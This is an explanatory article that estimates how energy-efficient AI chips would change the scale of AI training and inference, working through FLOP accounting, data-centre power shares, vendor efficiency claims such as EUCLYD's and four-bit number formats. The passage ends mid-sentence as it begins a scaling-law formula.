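# Energy-efficient AI hardware and the future scale of AI training and inference

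## What has to be estimated, and the quantities involved

Energy-efficient AI hardware performs more of the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence for each joule of electricity. Suppose a laboratory reports a chip that does the same work with a tenth of the energy. A forecaster then has to estimate how this would affect the size of AI systems. Developers might train much larger models, serve more users, build smaller data centres, or change very little. Reports of efficient chips are common, and many claim more than a tenfold gain. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that the Dutch start-up EUCLYD expects its planned server rack to be about 100 times more energy-efficient than leading competitors per piece of generated text. Shepherd's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (2026) reports a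 claim of up to 1,000 times for an image generator that runs on a new type of physical computing. Turning either figure into a forecast requires several other quantities, most of which describe the equipment and the businesses around the chip.

### The hardware and its work

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to render images; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters, and running one mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers together. GPUs perform this narrow set of operations in parallel, which makes them far more energy efficient than a collection of general-purpose processors (CPUs) doing the same calculations, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations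 for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026). The advantage varies widely by task, and *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) puts it between 10 and 1,000 times.

An accelerator reads the parameters from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The interconnect, made of wires or optical links, carries data within the chip, between chips and between racks. IO+'s *New chip brings powerful AI right to your device* (2026) describes data movement between memory and processing units as a major source of energy consumption in AI hardware. Each server holds several accelerators and ordinary CPUs, and the servers are mounted in racks in a data centre, which adds network switches, power conversion and cooling.

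Developers use AI hardware for training and inference. Training produces a model by passing large amounts of text or images through the network and adjusting the parameters a little at a time. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the largest or most capable of its day) takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and a single chatbot reply around 10<sup>14</sup>. One training run therefore takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies, or about a thousand for each of the roughly one billion people who used ChatGPT weekly in June 2026. A forecast has to cover both training and inference. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the power going to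 AI divides roughly equally between training, research experiments and inference.

### Operations, energy and money

Compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training or running a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that allows decimals. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs these operations. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, warns that common usage blurs the total and the rate, and that the abbreviation "FLOPS" makes the confusion worse. In the policy literature, *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) defines FLOPs as operations per second in a discussion of regulatory thresholds, although such thresholds usually count total operations.

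Energy efficiency is operations per joule (FLOP/J). Because one watt is one joule per second, the FLOP/s per watt on a specification sheet is the same quantity. Some companies quote the inverse, energy per operation. EUCLYD's first chip, for instance, uses 4.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, counts that step as two operations, which gives about 490 billion operations per joule.

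"The compute a capability needs" may mean a number of operations, an amount of energy or a sum of money. The number of operations depends on the model and its data. A common rule is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token processed, with about two to run the network forwards and about four to work backwards and find the adjustments to the parameters. The rule contains no term for hardware. The energy is the number of operations divided by the operations per joule actually achieved, and the money covers chips, buildings and electricity. Hardware that needs a tenth of the energy per operation therefore directly reduces the energy and part of the cost, but does not by itself change the number of operations.

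How much the cost falls depends on electricity's original share of it. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs. Assuming for illustration that electricity is a tenth of the total, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the total by 9 per cent. Smaller cooling and power equipment would add to the saving, but a more expensive chip could easily cancel it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the chain from money to results as two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, and the budget yields a model of performance *p*:

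*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)  and  *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*),  so  *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> is hardware price performance and *f*<sub>a</sub> is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how well a training method turns operations into performance. A chip's energy efficiency affects *f*<sub>h</sub> through the cost of running the chip, but it doesn't affect *f*<sub>a</sub>.

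Reported savings often combine the effects of better hardware and better algorithms. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000; by 2021 it cost $5, a fall of at least 200 times. Pilz and colleagues also give the underlying trends. The price performance of accelerators doubled about every two years, or by a factor of 4 over the period. Better algorithms halved the operations needed for that accuracy every nine months, a reduction by a factor of about 40. Together these give a factor of 160, reasonably close to the observed fall given how rough the trends are. On these figures, most of the saving came from better algorithms, and crediting all of it to better chips would overstate the hardware's contribution about fortyfold.

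Number formats complicate this separation. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number (16 in FP16, 4 in FP4). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) finds that each halving of precision typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. It also finds that, at an equal FLOP count, a model trained in a 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits. For these two formats, the operation count is therefore still a fair guide to model performance, and the shorter format saves time and energy.

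BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions, is harder to account for. The JRC suggests that the six in the training rule could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. It divides six by 38.3, the ratio between the energy that the two designs use per operation (7.66 picojoules against 0.20). This applies an energy saving to a formula that counts operations, which is hard to reconcile with the JRC's own advice to count the operations actually performed. Dropping every multiplication would only halve that count. Event-driven chips, which compute only when a signal arrives, are harder still to account for because, as *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* points out, their activity does not translate one-to-one into FLOP.

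### From electricity to operations

One identity links the power of a site to the arithmetic it can complete:

**operations completed = facility power × time × chips' share of that power × peak FLOP/J × utilisation**

Facility power is the electrical capacity of the whole site, in watts. Time is how long the equipment works on the job, in seconds. The chips' share is the fraction of the site's power that goes to the accelerators themselves. Peak FLOP/J is an accelerator's maximum rate of operations divided by its rated power. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum rate which a real workload achieves. The share and the utilisation are pure numbers, and the other units cancel:

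(joules / second) × seconds × (FLOP / joule) = FLOP

As an example with round numbers, a one-megawatt site draws a million joules each second. If 40 per cent of that energy reaches the accelerators, they receive 400,000 joules each second. At a peak efficiency of 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J, they could perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, but at 40 per cent utilisation they perform 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

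Analysts who know how many chips a developer used can use a shorter method. Epoch AI multiplies chip-time by peak FLOP/s and by utilisation. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip to train. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, so at an assumed utilisation of 0.3 the total is 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The two methods agree because facility power times the chips' share equals the number of chips times their rated power, and the rated power cancels because peak FLOP/J is peak FLOP/s divided by rated power. The longer method is useful when analysts know the power but not the chips. Epoch AI sometimes uses it to estimate a computing cluster's performance from its power capacity and the efficiency of the chips it most likely contains.

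Two estimates imply that GPUs draw less than half of an AI data centre's power. For a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that the servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, that switches and other computing equipment raise this by a factor of 1.14, and that cooling and electrical losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4 at peak load. The total is 2.44 times the GPUs' power, so the GPUs account for about 41 per cent of it. For large clusters of Nvidia's older H100, EPRI gives about 1,500 watts per chip, of which the chip's rated power of 700 watts is 47 per cent.

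This matters for the tenfold chip because the factors in the identity do not move independently. Suppose the new accelerator uses a tenth of the energy per operation, while the CPUs, off-chip memory, switches and links around it use as much per operation as before. On Epoch AI's ratios, the whole facility's energy per operation falls by a factor of only about 2.1, because peak FLOP/J rises tenfold but the chips' share drops from 41 per cent to under 9. Designers would presumably reduce the surrounding equipment's energy use as well, so the actual factor would probably be higher than 2.1.

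Utilisation can shift in a similar way. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of their chips' peak performance according to Epoch AI, and 30 to 40 per cent according to EPRI, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network. A new chip that computes faster but has the same memory and network links will probably spend more of its time waiting.

Some factors in the identity are also easy to count twice. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) explains that an efficiency figure may describe either peak performance or the performance a machine sustained on a real task. The Green500 ranking of supercomputers, for example, uses sustained performance on a standard test. A sustained figure already includes utilisation, so multiplying by utilisation again would understate the result by half or more. Likewise, a figure for a whole rack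 already includes part of the overhead. Facility power here means rated capacity. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw on average about 70 per cent of their rating, so putting metered electricity into the identity without changing anything else gives an answer roughly 30 per cent too low.

### What a gain in efficiency leaves open

The identity holds whatever developers choose to do. If a facility completed twice as many operations per joule, its operator could do the same work with half the power, twice the work with the same power, or something in between. The choice depends largely on the binding constraint, which is the input (power, chips, memory or money) that limits how much compute a developer can run. A company with plenty of chips but no way to get more grid power would probably use the gain to compute more, while one that cannot buy enough chips would mostly just have a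 smaller electricity bill.

EPRI says of its own forecast of power demand that a breakthrough in energy efficiency could speed up the growth of compute instead of slowing the growth of power use, especially where power is the limit. It adds that existing plans for very large data centres are some evidence that power is not yet the limit. Use also rises when a service becomes cheaper or more efficient, an effect called rebound. So far, demand for compute has outpaced hardware efficiency gains of roughly 40 per cent a year, on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. When the cost of training falls, Pilz and colleagues expect an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets better performance from the same budget. The biggest spenders can therefore stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

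These questions matter for compute governance, which means regulating AI through chips and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute suits this purpose because governments can detect it, deny access to it and measure it, and because a small number of companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Efficiency gains could make large sites harder to detect, since they are detectable partly through the power they draw. However, these gains would not change a limit expressed in operations, such as the EU AI Act's 10<sup>25</sup>, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

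A forecaster therefore starts by checking what the laboratory measured and what baseline it used. The forecaster then works out whether the gain comes from arithmetic and number formats or from memory and links, and estimates how much further CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present chips, can improve. The next step is to estimate how the gain affects training runs and inference. The forecaster then examines the evidence for alternative substrates, hardware that computes by other physical means such as analog, optical or superconducting circuits, and compares adopting one with buying more silicon. Finally, the forecaster considers legal thresholds, export controls and the detection of large computing sites before making an overall judgement.

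## Checking an energy-efficiency claim

An efficiency claim compares two machines, and choices about either one can inflate the ratio. A reader can catch most of the inflation by checking six things: the number format, whether the rates are peak or sustained, how much equipment the figure covers, whether anyone measured it, the workload, and the comparison machine.

### The six checks

Precision is the first thing to check because the other figures mean little without it. EUCLYD's planned chip package would perform 8 quadrillion operations per second in FP16 and 32 quadrillion in FP4. A company that compared the FP4 rate of such a chip with the FP16 rate of an older one would gain a factor of four from the precision alone. The saving is real for a model that still works well with four-bit numbers, but if the older chip also supports a shorter format, the comparison should use its rate in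 that format. Peak rates can also include sparsity, meaning that the manufacturer counts certain multiplications by zero that the chip skips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses only non-sparse rates.

The next check is whether the performance figures being compared are both peak or both sustained. Large training runs reach only 30 to 50 per cent of peak, so a company that compares its own peak with a competitor's sustained rate can double or triple its apparent advantage. The same check applies to power. Pilz and colleagues divide peak FLOP/s by peak power, but they note that efficiency in practice is the realised rate divided by the average power. A chip that runs at 40 per cent of its peak rate while drawing 70 per cent of its rated power achieves 57 per cent of its rated efficiency.

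An efficiency figure may cover a circuit, a chip, a rack or a whole data centre. At the VLSI Symposium (2026), engineers from the chip manufacturer TSMC reported up to 234.4 trillion operations per second per watt for a unit that calculates inside its memory. That is about 167 times the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, which is about 1.4 trillion per watt in FP16, but the two figures are not directly comparable. TSMC's covers one block on a test chip, while Nvidia's covers a complete accelerator with its memory, and the number formats may differ as well. Energy tests can also leave out parts of a system. Ritchie points out in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the AI Energy Score, a set of benchmarks for AI models, counts only the electricity that the GPUs use.

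Some efficiency claims are about hardware that nobody has built. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes Frostbite, a general-purpose processor from the start-up Architect Labs. The company claims 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core, but the figure comes from a simulated design. The design's clock speed fell from 800 megahertz in an early version to 500 in the final layout, before any chip was manufactured. A projection for a complete system is even weaker evidence, because it adds assumptions about memory, software and cooling.

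Frostbite's efficiency advantage also depended heavily on the workload. Architect Labs tuned the design on ten programs, where it averaged 6.02 times the efficiency of the comparison core. On 15 other programs it averaged 3.83 times, and the individual results ranged from 1.15 to 23.12. Reporting only the best program would have given a figure five times the overall average.

For language models, batch size and response time matter as much as the choice of model. A batch is a group of requests that a chip processes together. The chip can read a parameter from memory once and use it for the whole batch, so a large batch needs less energy per token, but each user generally waits longer. A company can therefore make its own machine look many times more efficient than a competitor's by running its own with a full batch and the competitor's with a single user.

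The last thing to check is the baseline chip. A team at National Taiwan University has built two chips for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. According to 聯合新聞網's *台大團隊開發高能效學習晶片 可助生成式AI地端應用發展*, the first performs up to 99.2 trillion operations per second per watt, which is 2.6 to 162 times better than earlier transformer chips, depending on the chip used for comparison. The second reaches 157 trillion, but its advantage is only 1.6 to 7.6 times because the team compares it with chips that can train models as well as run them. Architect Labs doesn't name the core it uses for comparison, for what it calls legal reasons.

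The effects of number format, measurement boundary and chip age multiply. Suppose a company compares the peak FP4 efficiency of a bare chip with the FP16 efficiency of a whole data centre full of three-year-old competing chips. The difference in format contributes a factor of 4, the difference in boundary about 2.4 on Epoch AI's ratios, and three years of ordinary progress at 40 per cent a year about 2.7. The company could announce an efficiency gain of more than 25 times for a chip no better than its current rivals.

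### How fast efficiency improves anyway

The annual rate of 40 per cent comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers leading GPUs and TPUs. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI takes its hardware data from manufacturers' datasheets for more than 180 accelerators, so the trend describes rated peak efficiency. The most efficient chips in FP16 at that time were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J, and the H100, at up to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J.

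Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of complete AI supercomputers improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. They took 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up, divided each one's peak 16-bit computing rate by the power requirement of its data centre, and fitted a trend. Where no power figure was reported, they estimated it from the number and type of chips. At this rate of improvement, the same computation needs about 25 per cent less energy each year. The most efficient conventional supercomputers improved almost as fast, by a factor of 1.31 a year.

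Over six years, the two rates compound to gains of 7.5 times for chips and 5.8 times for supercomputers. The difference may not be real, since the chip rate of 1.40 lies inside the confidence interval for supercomputers. If it is real, the equipment around the chips is an unlikely cause. Pilz and colleagues' power estimates assume a fixed ratio between the power of the chips and that of all the computing equipment, so they wouldn't reflect slower efficiency gains in CPUs and switches. Cooling and power conversion improved by less than 5 per cent a year, which would make the data-centre rate faster than the chip rate.

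A more likely explanation is that the two trends follow different chips. Epoch AI tracks leading hardware. The supercomputers qualify by total performance and contain whatever chips their owners had bought, often some time after the chips were released.

Neither calculation includes chips from 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also predates power data for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Epoch AI's 2026 overview of AI energy use still gave roughly 40 per cent. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, instead tracks performance per dollar, which has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Energy efficiency probably moves in similar steps, because Pilz and colleagues saw it jump whenever a new chip became available. Forty per cent is therefore a reasonable long-run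 assumption, but it doesn't reliably predict the growth in any single year.

### What a better chip is worth to a data centre

A gain at the chip still has to be converted into a gain for the whole site. Epoch AI's power ratios for Nvidia's GB200 systems, published in December 2025, give this breakdown at peak load:

| Use of power | Share of total (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Rest of the servers (CPUs, links, storage) | 22% |
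| Switches and other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses and lighting | 29% |

The figures for computing equipment come from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs. The overhead factor for cooling and losses is the average of two industry estimates, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Real sites will differ, partly because the efficiency of air-cooled and water-cooled chillers varies by up to a factor of two.

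Other estimates attribute a larger share of energy to chips and servers. Ritchie puts GPUs at 50 to 60 per cent of the energy used in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by cloud companies. Brookings, an American think tank, puts whole servers at around 75 per cent in large sites built for AI, compared with 63 per cent on Epoch AI's ratios. Part of the gap may arise because Epoch AI describes peak load, while cooling overhead is usually lower when averaged over a year.

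To see what a better chip is worth, suppose a data centre uses one unit of energy for a job and its chips account for a fraction *f* of that. New chips that need only 1/*k* of the energy reduce their part to *f*/*k*, while everything else stays at 1 − *f*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

**overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)**

With *f* = 0.4 and *k* = 10, the new total is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 times the original, so the overall gain is 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56. The same formula is called Amdahl's law in computing, where it gives the overall speedup from accelerating one part of a computation.

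The true gain is larger, because cooling and conversion losses fall when the chips draw less power. If these losses stay proportional to the power of the computing equipment, they cancel out of the ratio, and *f* becomes the chips' share of that equipment's power. By Epoch AI's ratios, this share is 57 per cent, so a chip that is ten times as efficient gives the overall gain of about 2.1 times stated earlier.

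| Improvement in the chips (*k*) | Overall gain, all else fixed (*f* = 0.4) | Overall gain, cooling and losses in proportion (*f* = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 10 times | 1.56 | 2.07 |
| 100 times | 1.66 | 2.31 |
| No energy at all | 1.67 | 2.34 |

Improving chip efficiency a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves very little extra energy because, if all else is fixed, the chips use only about 6 per cent of the energy after the tenfold gain. A very efficient chip is valuable mainly if memory, links and CPUs improve with it. The same formula works for those parts, with *f* set to their own share.

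### EUCLYD's hundredfold claim

EUCLYD's "100 times" claim covers a whole rack, so the formula does not reduce it much. Cooling and power conversion would add a similar proportion to the energy use of any rack of this kind. The other checks matter more here, starting with what has been built.

Engineers Online's *Euclyd krijgt eerste programmeerbare AI-processor binnen tien weken aan de praat* (2026) reports that a system with several of the first chips ran a complete language model in the laboratory ten weeks after the chips arrived from Samsung's factory. This is the chip that needs 4.1 picojoules for each multiplication and addition. The rack is still a plan, and full production is due in 2028, according to IO+.

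IO+'s *Euclyd promises an exascale token factory with minimal power draw* (2025) reported the same rack specifications and the same hundredfold figure more than a year earlier, when EUCLYD had no chip. The company had calculated how its design would run Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick and compared the result with "leading alternatives". By April 2026, according to IO+'s *Euclyd wants to raise €100 million and take on Nvidia* (2026), the company was comparing itself with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation but still claimed "up to 100 times". Either the original figure was conservative or the company did not update it when the baseline changed. If the figure was right for the competitors of 2025, three years of progress at 40 per cent a year would reduce it to about 36 by the time the rack is in full production.

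The rack's specifications are detailed enough to check. It would hold 32 packages, perform 1.024 × 10<sup>18</sup> FP4 operations per second and draw 125 kilowatts:

1.024 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s ÷ 125,000 W = 8.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J

EUCLYD projects 7.68 million tokens per second across all users:

125,000 W ÷ 7,680,000 tokens/s = 0.016 J per token

The H100's figure of 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> is for FP16. In that format, EUCLYD's rack would reach about 2.0 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 1.5 times the H100. This comparison is slightly unfair to EUCLYD, because its figure covers a rack and the H100's covers only the accelerator. The first result is almost six times the H100's figure, but the two are for different number formats.

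EUCLYD's existing chip needs 4.1 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition, about three times the roughly 1.4 picojoules an H100 needs at its FP16 peak. The comparison is rough because EUCLYD's figure has no stated number format and may leave out memory. The chip also uses an older 8-nanometre manufacturing process, and EUCLYD expects less than 1 picojoule at 2 nanometres. But if Epoch AI's trend continued from the MTIA's 2024 figure, leading chips would need only about 0.25 picojoules in FP16 by 2028. More efficient arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain a hundredfold advantage.

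A comparison with a current rack leads to the same conclusion. IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* (2026) notes that EUCLYD's rack would draw about as much power as today's leading AI racks. One of these is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and draws roughly 120 kilowatts. Nvidia rates it at about 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in FP4, which works out to about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J. EUCLYD's planned rack would be about 1.4 times as efficient. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high that includes sparsity, and by that figure its rack would be more efficient than EUCLYD's.

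Peak arithmetic therefore leaves a factor of about 70 to explain, and this would have to come from utilisation. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, which makes it possible to work out how busy each rack would have to be for the claim to hold:

| | EUCLYD rack (projected) | GB200 rack, if 100 times less efficient |
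|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 0.016 J | 1.6 J |
| Tokens per second | 7.68 million | about 74,000 |
| Share of FP4 peak in use | 26% | 0.35% |

A utilisation of 26 per cent is ambitious but possible for inference. A GPU rack can run at only 0.35 per cent of its peak when it serves a few users very quickly, because the chips then spend nearly all their time reading parameters from memory. It should do considerably better with large batches. If the Nvidia rack reached 5 per cent of its peak, EUCLYD's advantage would fall to about 7 times.

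Published speeds do not show which case applies because they measure different things, as IO+ warned in 2025. Nvidia has reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of Maverick on a DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. EUCLYD's figure of 7.68 million tokens per second is the total for a rack serving many users.

EUCLYD's case depends largely on memory. The company claims that each package can move 8,000 terabytes per second, according to IO+. *Euclyd raises $230M+ to develop chips for AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company plans to design processor and memory together. Memory that fast could keep the processors busy even with small batches. The advantage over GPUs might then be very large for fast replies and much smaller for bulk work, where GPUs can also use large batches. The 4.1-picojoule figure is for arithmetic, so it can't be used to test this.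 Until someone measures the complete rack, a forecaster could treat a severalfold gain as plausible and a hundredfold gain as unproven.

### Independent measurement

A useful test would run the same model on a complete EUCLYD rack and a complete current Nvidia rack, and measure the electricity drawn at each rack's power supply. Both would have to meet the same answer quality and minimum speed per user while testers recorded joules per token. The test should be repeated at several speeds, from a handful of users to a full batch, because a single operating point could favour either machine. Each side should also be free to use its best number format if the answers remain equally good.

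TechRadar noted at the 2025 launch that EUCLYD's efficiency claims had not been independently tested. Running a language model on the first chips showed that they work, but it was not an independent test of their efficiency.

Public benchmarks provide some of the methods. MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets standard tasks with rules for accuracy and, in some tests, response time. Its energy measurements, called MLPerf Power, record the electricity a system uses during the task. This avoids several of the problems above, since companies run the same work under the same rules. However, participation is voluntary, so a company with a disappointing result can choose not to submit it. Pilz and colleagues concluded that voluntary submissions leave too little data for reliable trends.

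*Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026), from the newsletter of ML.ENERGY, a research project on the energy use of AI models, introduces an analysis of how a year of software optimisation changed energy consumption for the same model on the same hardware. Because of such software progress, a GPU's benchmark result from last year may understate the GPU's efficiency today. A start-up that uses an old result as the baseline for its new chip may therefore be taking credit for software improvements that Nvidia's customers already have.

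## Gains in arithmetic and number formats

Apart from making better transistors, chip designers can get more arithmetic per joule mainly by sharing control circuitry among many multipliers or by using fewer bits for each number. Current AI chips already have most of the gain from sharing circuitry. Using fewer bits accounts for most of the headline improvement since 2022, but it can add little more because the newest formats already use only four bits.

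### What a multiply-add costs

A digital circuit represents each bit as a voltage on a wire. To change the bit, transistors switch and charge or discharge the wire, which uses a small amount of energy. The energy an operation uses therefore depends mainly on how many transistors and wires change state.

Multiplying two numbers takes far more energy than adding them because the circuit must compute many single-digit products and then add them up. Two 4-digit binary numbers give 4 × 4 = 16 products, and two 8-digit numbers give 64. The energy a multiplier uses therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, while the energy an adder uses grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that, on an older 45-nanometre process, an 8-bit multiplication took 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit multiplication took 3.1, about 16 times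 as much. The corresponding additions took 0.03 and 0.1 picojoules.

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies their significant digits and adds their exponents, which set the scale. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has 8 significant binary digits and FP4, a 4-bit format, has 2, so each FP4 multiplication needs 4 single-digit products instead of 64. Yet Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply FP4 matrices only four to six times as fast as BF16 ones, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). One likely reason is that the chip still has to move each number to the multiplier, and the resources this takes fall only in proportion to the number of bits. The chip also adds up the results in 32 bits whatever the input format.

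Control costs explain why AI chips have matrix units, blocks of circuitry that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. A general-purpose processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, reads the numbers from a small local store, calculates, and writes back the result. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has used figures in talks of about 30 picojoules for this overhead and 1.5 for an FP16 multiply-add. With those figures, the saving works as follows:

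1. With one multiply-add per instruction, each costs 30 + 1.5 = 31.5 picojoules.
2. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids takes 64 multiply-adds. If one instruction starts them all, the total is 30 + 64 × 1.5 = 126 picojoules, or about 2 for each, which is 16 times less.
3. Separate instructions would read 128 input numbers for this work. The matrix unit reads the 32 numbers in the two grids once and uses each of them four times.

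After this step, the overhead is 24 per cent of the total, so a chip with no control overhead would improve on the matrix unit by a factor of only 1.3. A start-up that promises a tenfold gain from simpler control circuits would therefore have to be comparing its chip with something other than a modern GPU.

Nvidia's GPUs have also supported one form of sparsity, the skipping of multiplications by zero, since 2020. If two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the peak rate doubles. Developers have to force a model into this pattern without losing too much accuracy. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) explains that zeros in irregular positions are harder to exploit because the chip has to track where they are and some of its units may stand idle.

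### Four-bit numbers with shared scales

An FP4 number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The values in a neural network vary much more widely, so each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that the chip multiplies back in. FP8, which many developers already use for training, has 256 codes and can share a scale factor across larger blocks.

The two main four-bit formats differ in their scales. In MXFP4, an open industry standard, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale that can take fractional values, and a further scale applies to the whole grid. Suppose the largest number in a block is 2.25. NVFP4 can use a scale of 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.375, which turns the largest number into exactly 6. MXFP4 has to round that scale up to 0.5. Leaving out the grid-wide scale, four numbers from the block come out like this:

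| Original | Stored in NVFP4 | Decoded | Stored in MXFP4 | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 6 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.00 |
| −1.10 | −3 | −1.125 | −2 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MXFP4 happens to be more accurate for 0.25, but its value for the largest number is off by 11 per cent. Both formats round the smallest number to zero. An unusually large value makes small numbers in the same block harder to represent, so smaller blocks help by limiting how many numbers it affects. However, smaller blocks use more memory per number. With an 8-bit scale, a block of 16 takes 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for a block of 32.

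### Training in four bits

Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference, because training adds up a very large number of small adjustments and a consistent bias can accumulate. Nvidia used four remedies. It kept about 15 per cent of the main layers in higher precision, and it used the same rounded parameters when running the network forwards and backwards. It also mixed the numbers within small groups before some multiplications, to spread out extreme values. It rounded the adjustments up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, 2.4 becomes 3 in 40 per cent of cases and 2 in the rest.

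With these remedies, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token, stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent above it. The two models scored about the same on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62 per cent. The NVFP4 model's average coding score was lower, at 56.7 compared with 59.5, but Nvidia suspects the gap is partly noise.

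Other teams have since tried different models and methods. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best parts of several earlier methods. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares both formats on a Llama model, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) introduces a correction for extreme values. The gaps below are relative to BF16.

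| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 about 1.5%, MXFP4 about 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active per token | 1 trillion | NVFP4 under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | NVFP4 0.87–1.34% with Nvidia's software, MXFP4 2.11–6.53% |
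| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | NVFP4 0.94%, or 0.59% with the correction |

The gap doesn't seem to grow with model size. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which describes four-bit training on up to 25 trillion tokens, reports a gap of under 1 per cent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6 per cent for one with 8 billion. These models are small by current standards. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of a recent frontier run.

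Short experiments can also mislead. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into four bits, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then failed. Their ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker methods often looked better at first. Results from the two shortest runs in the table therefore deserve less weight.

A loss gap of about 1 per cent sounds negligible, but closing it can be expensive. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, relate the loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and tokens *D*. A simplified version with low precision is

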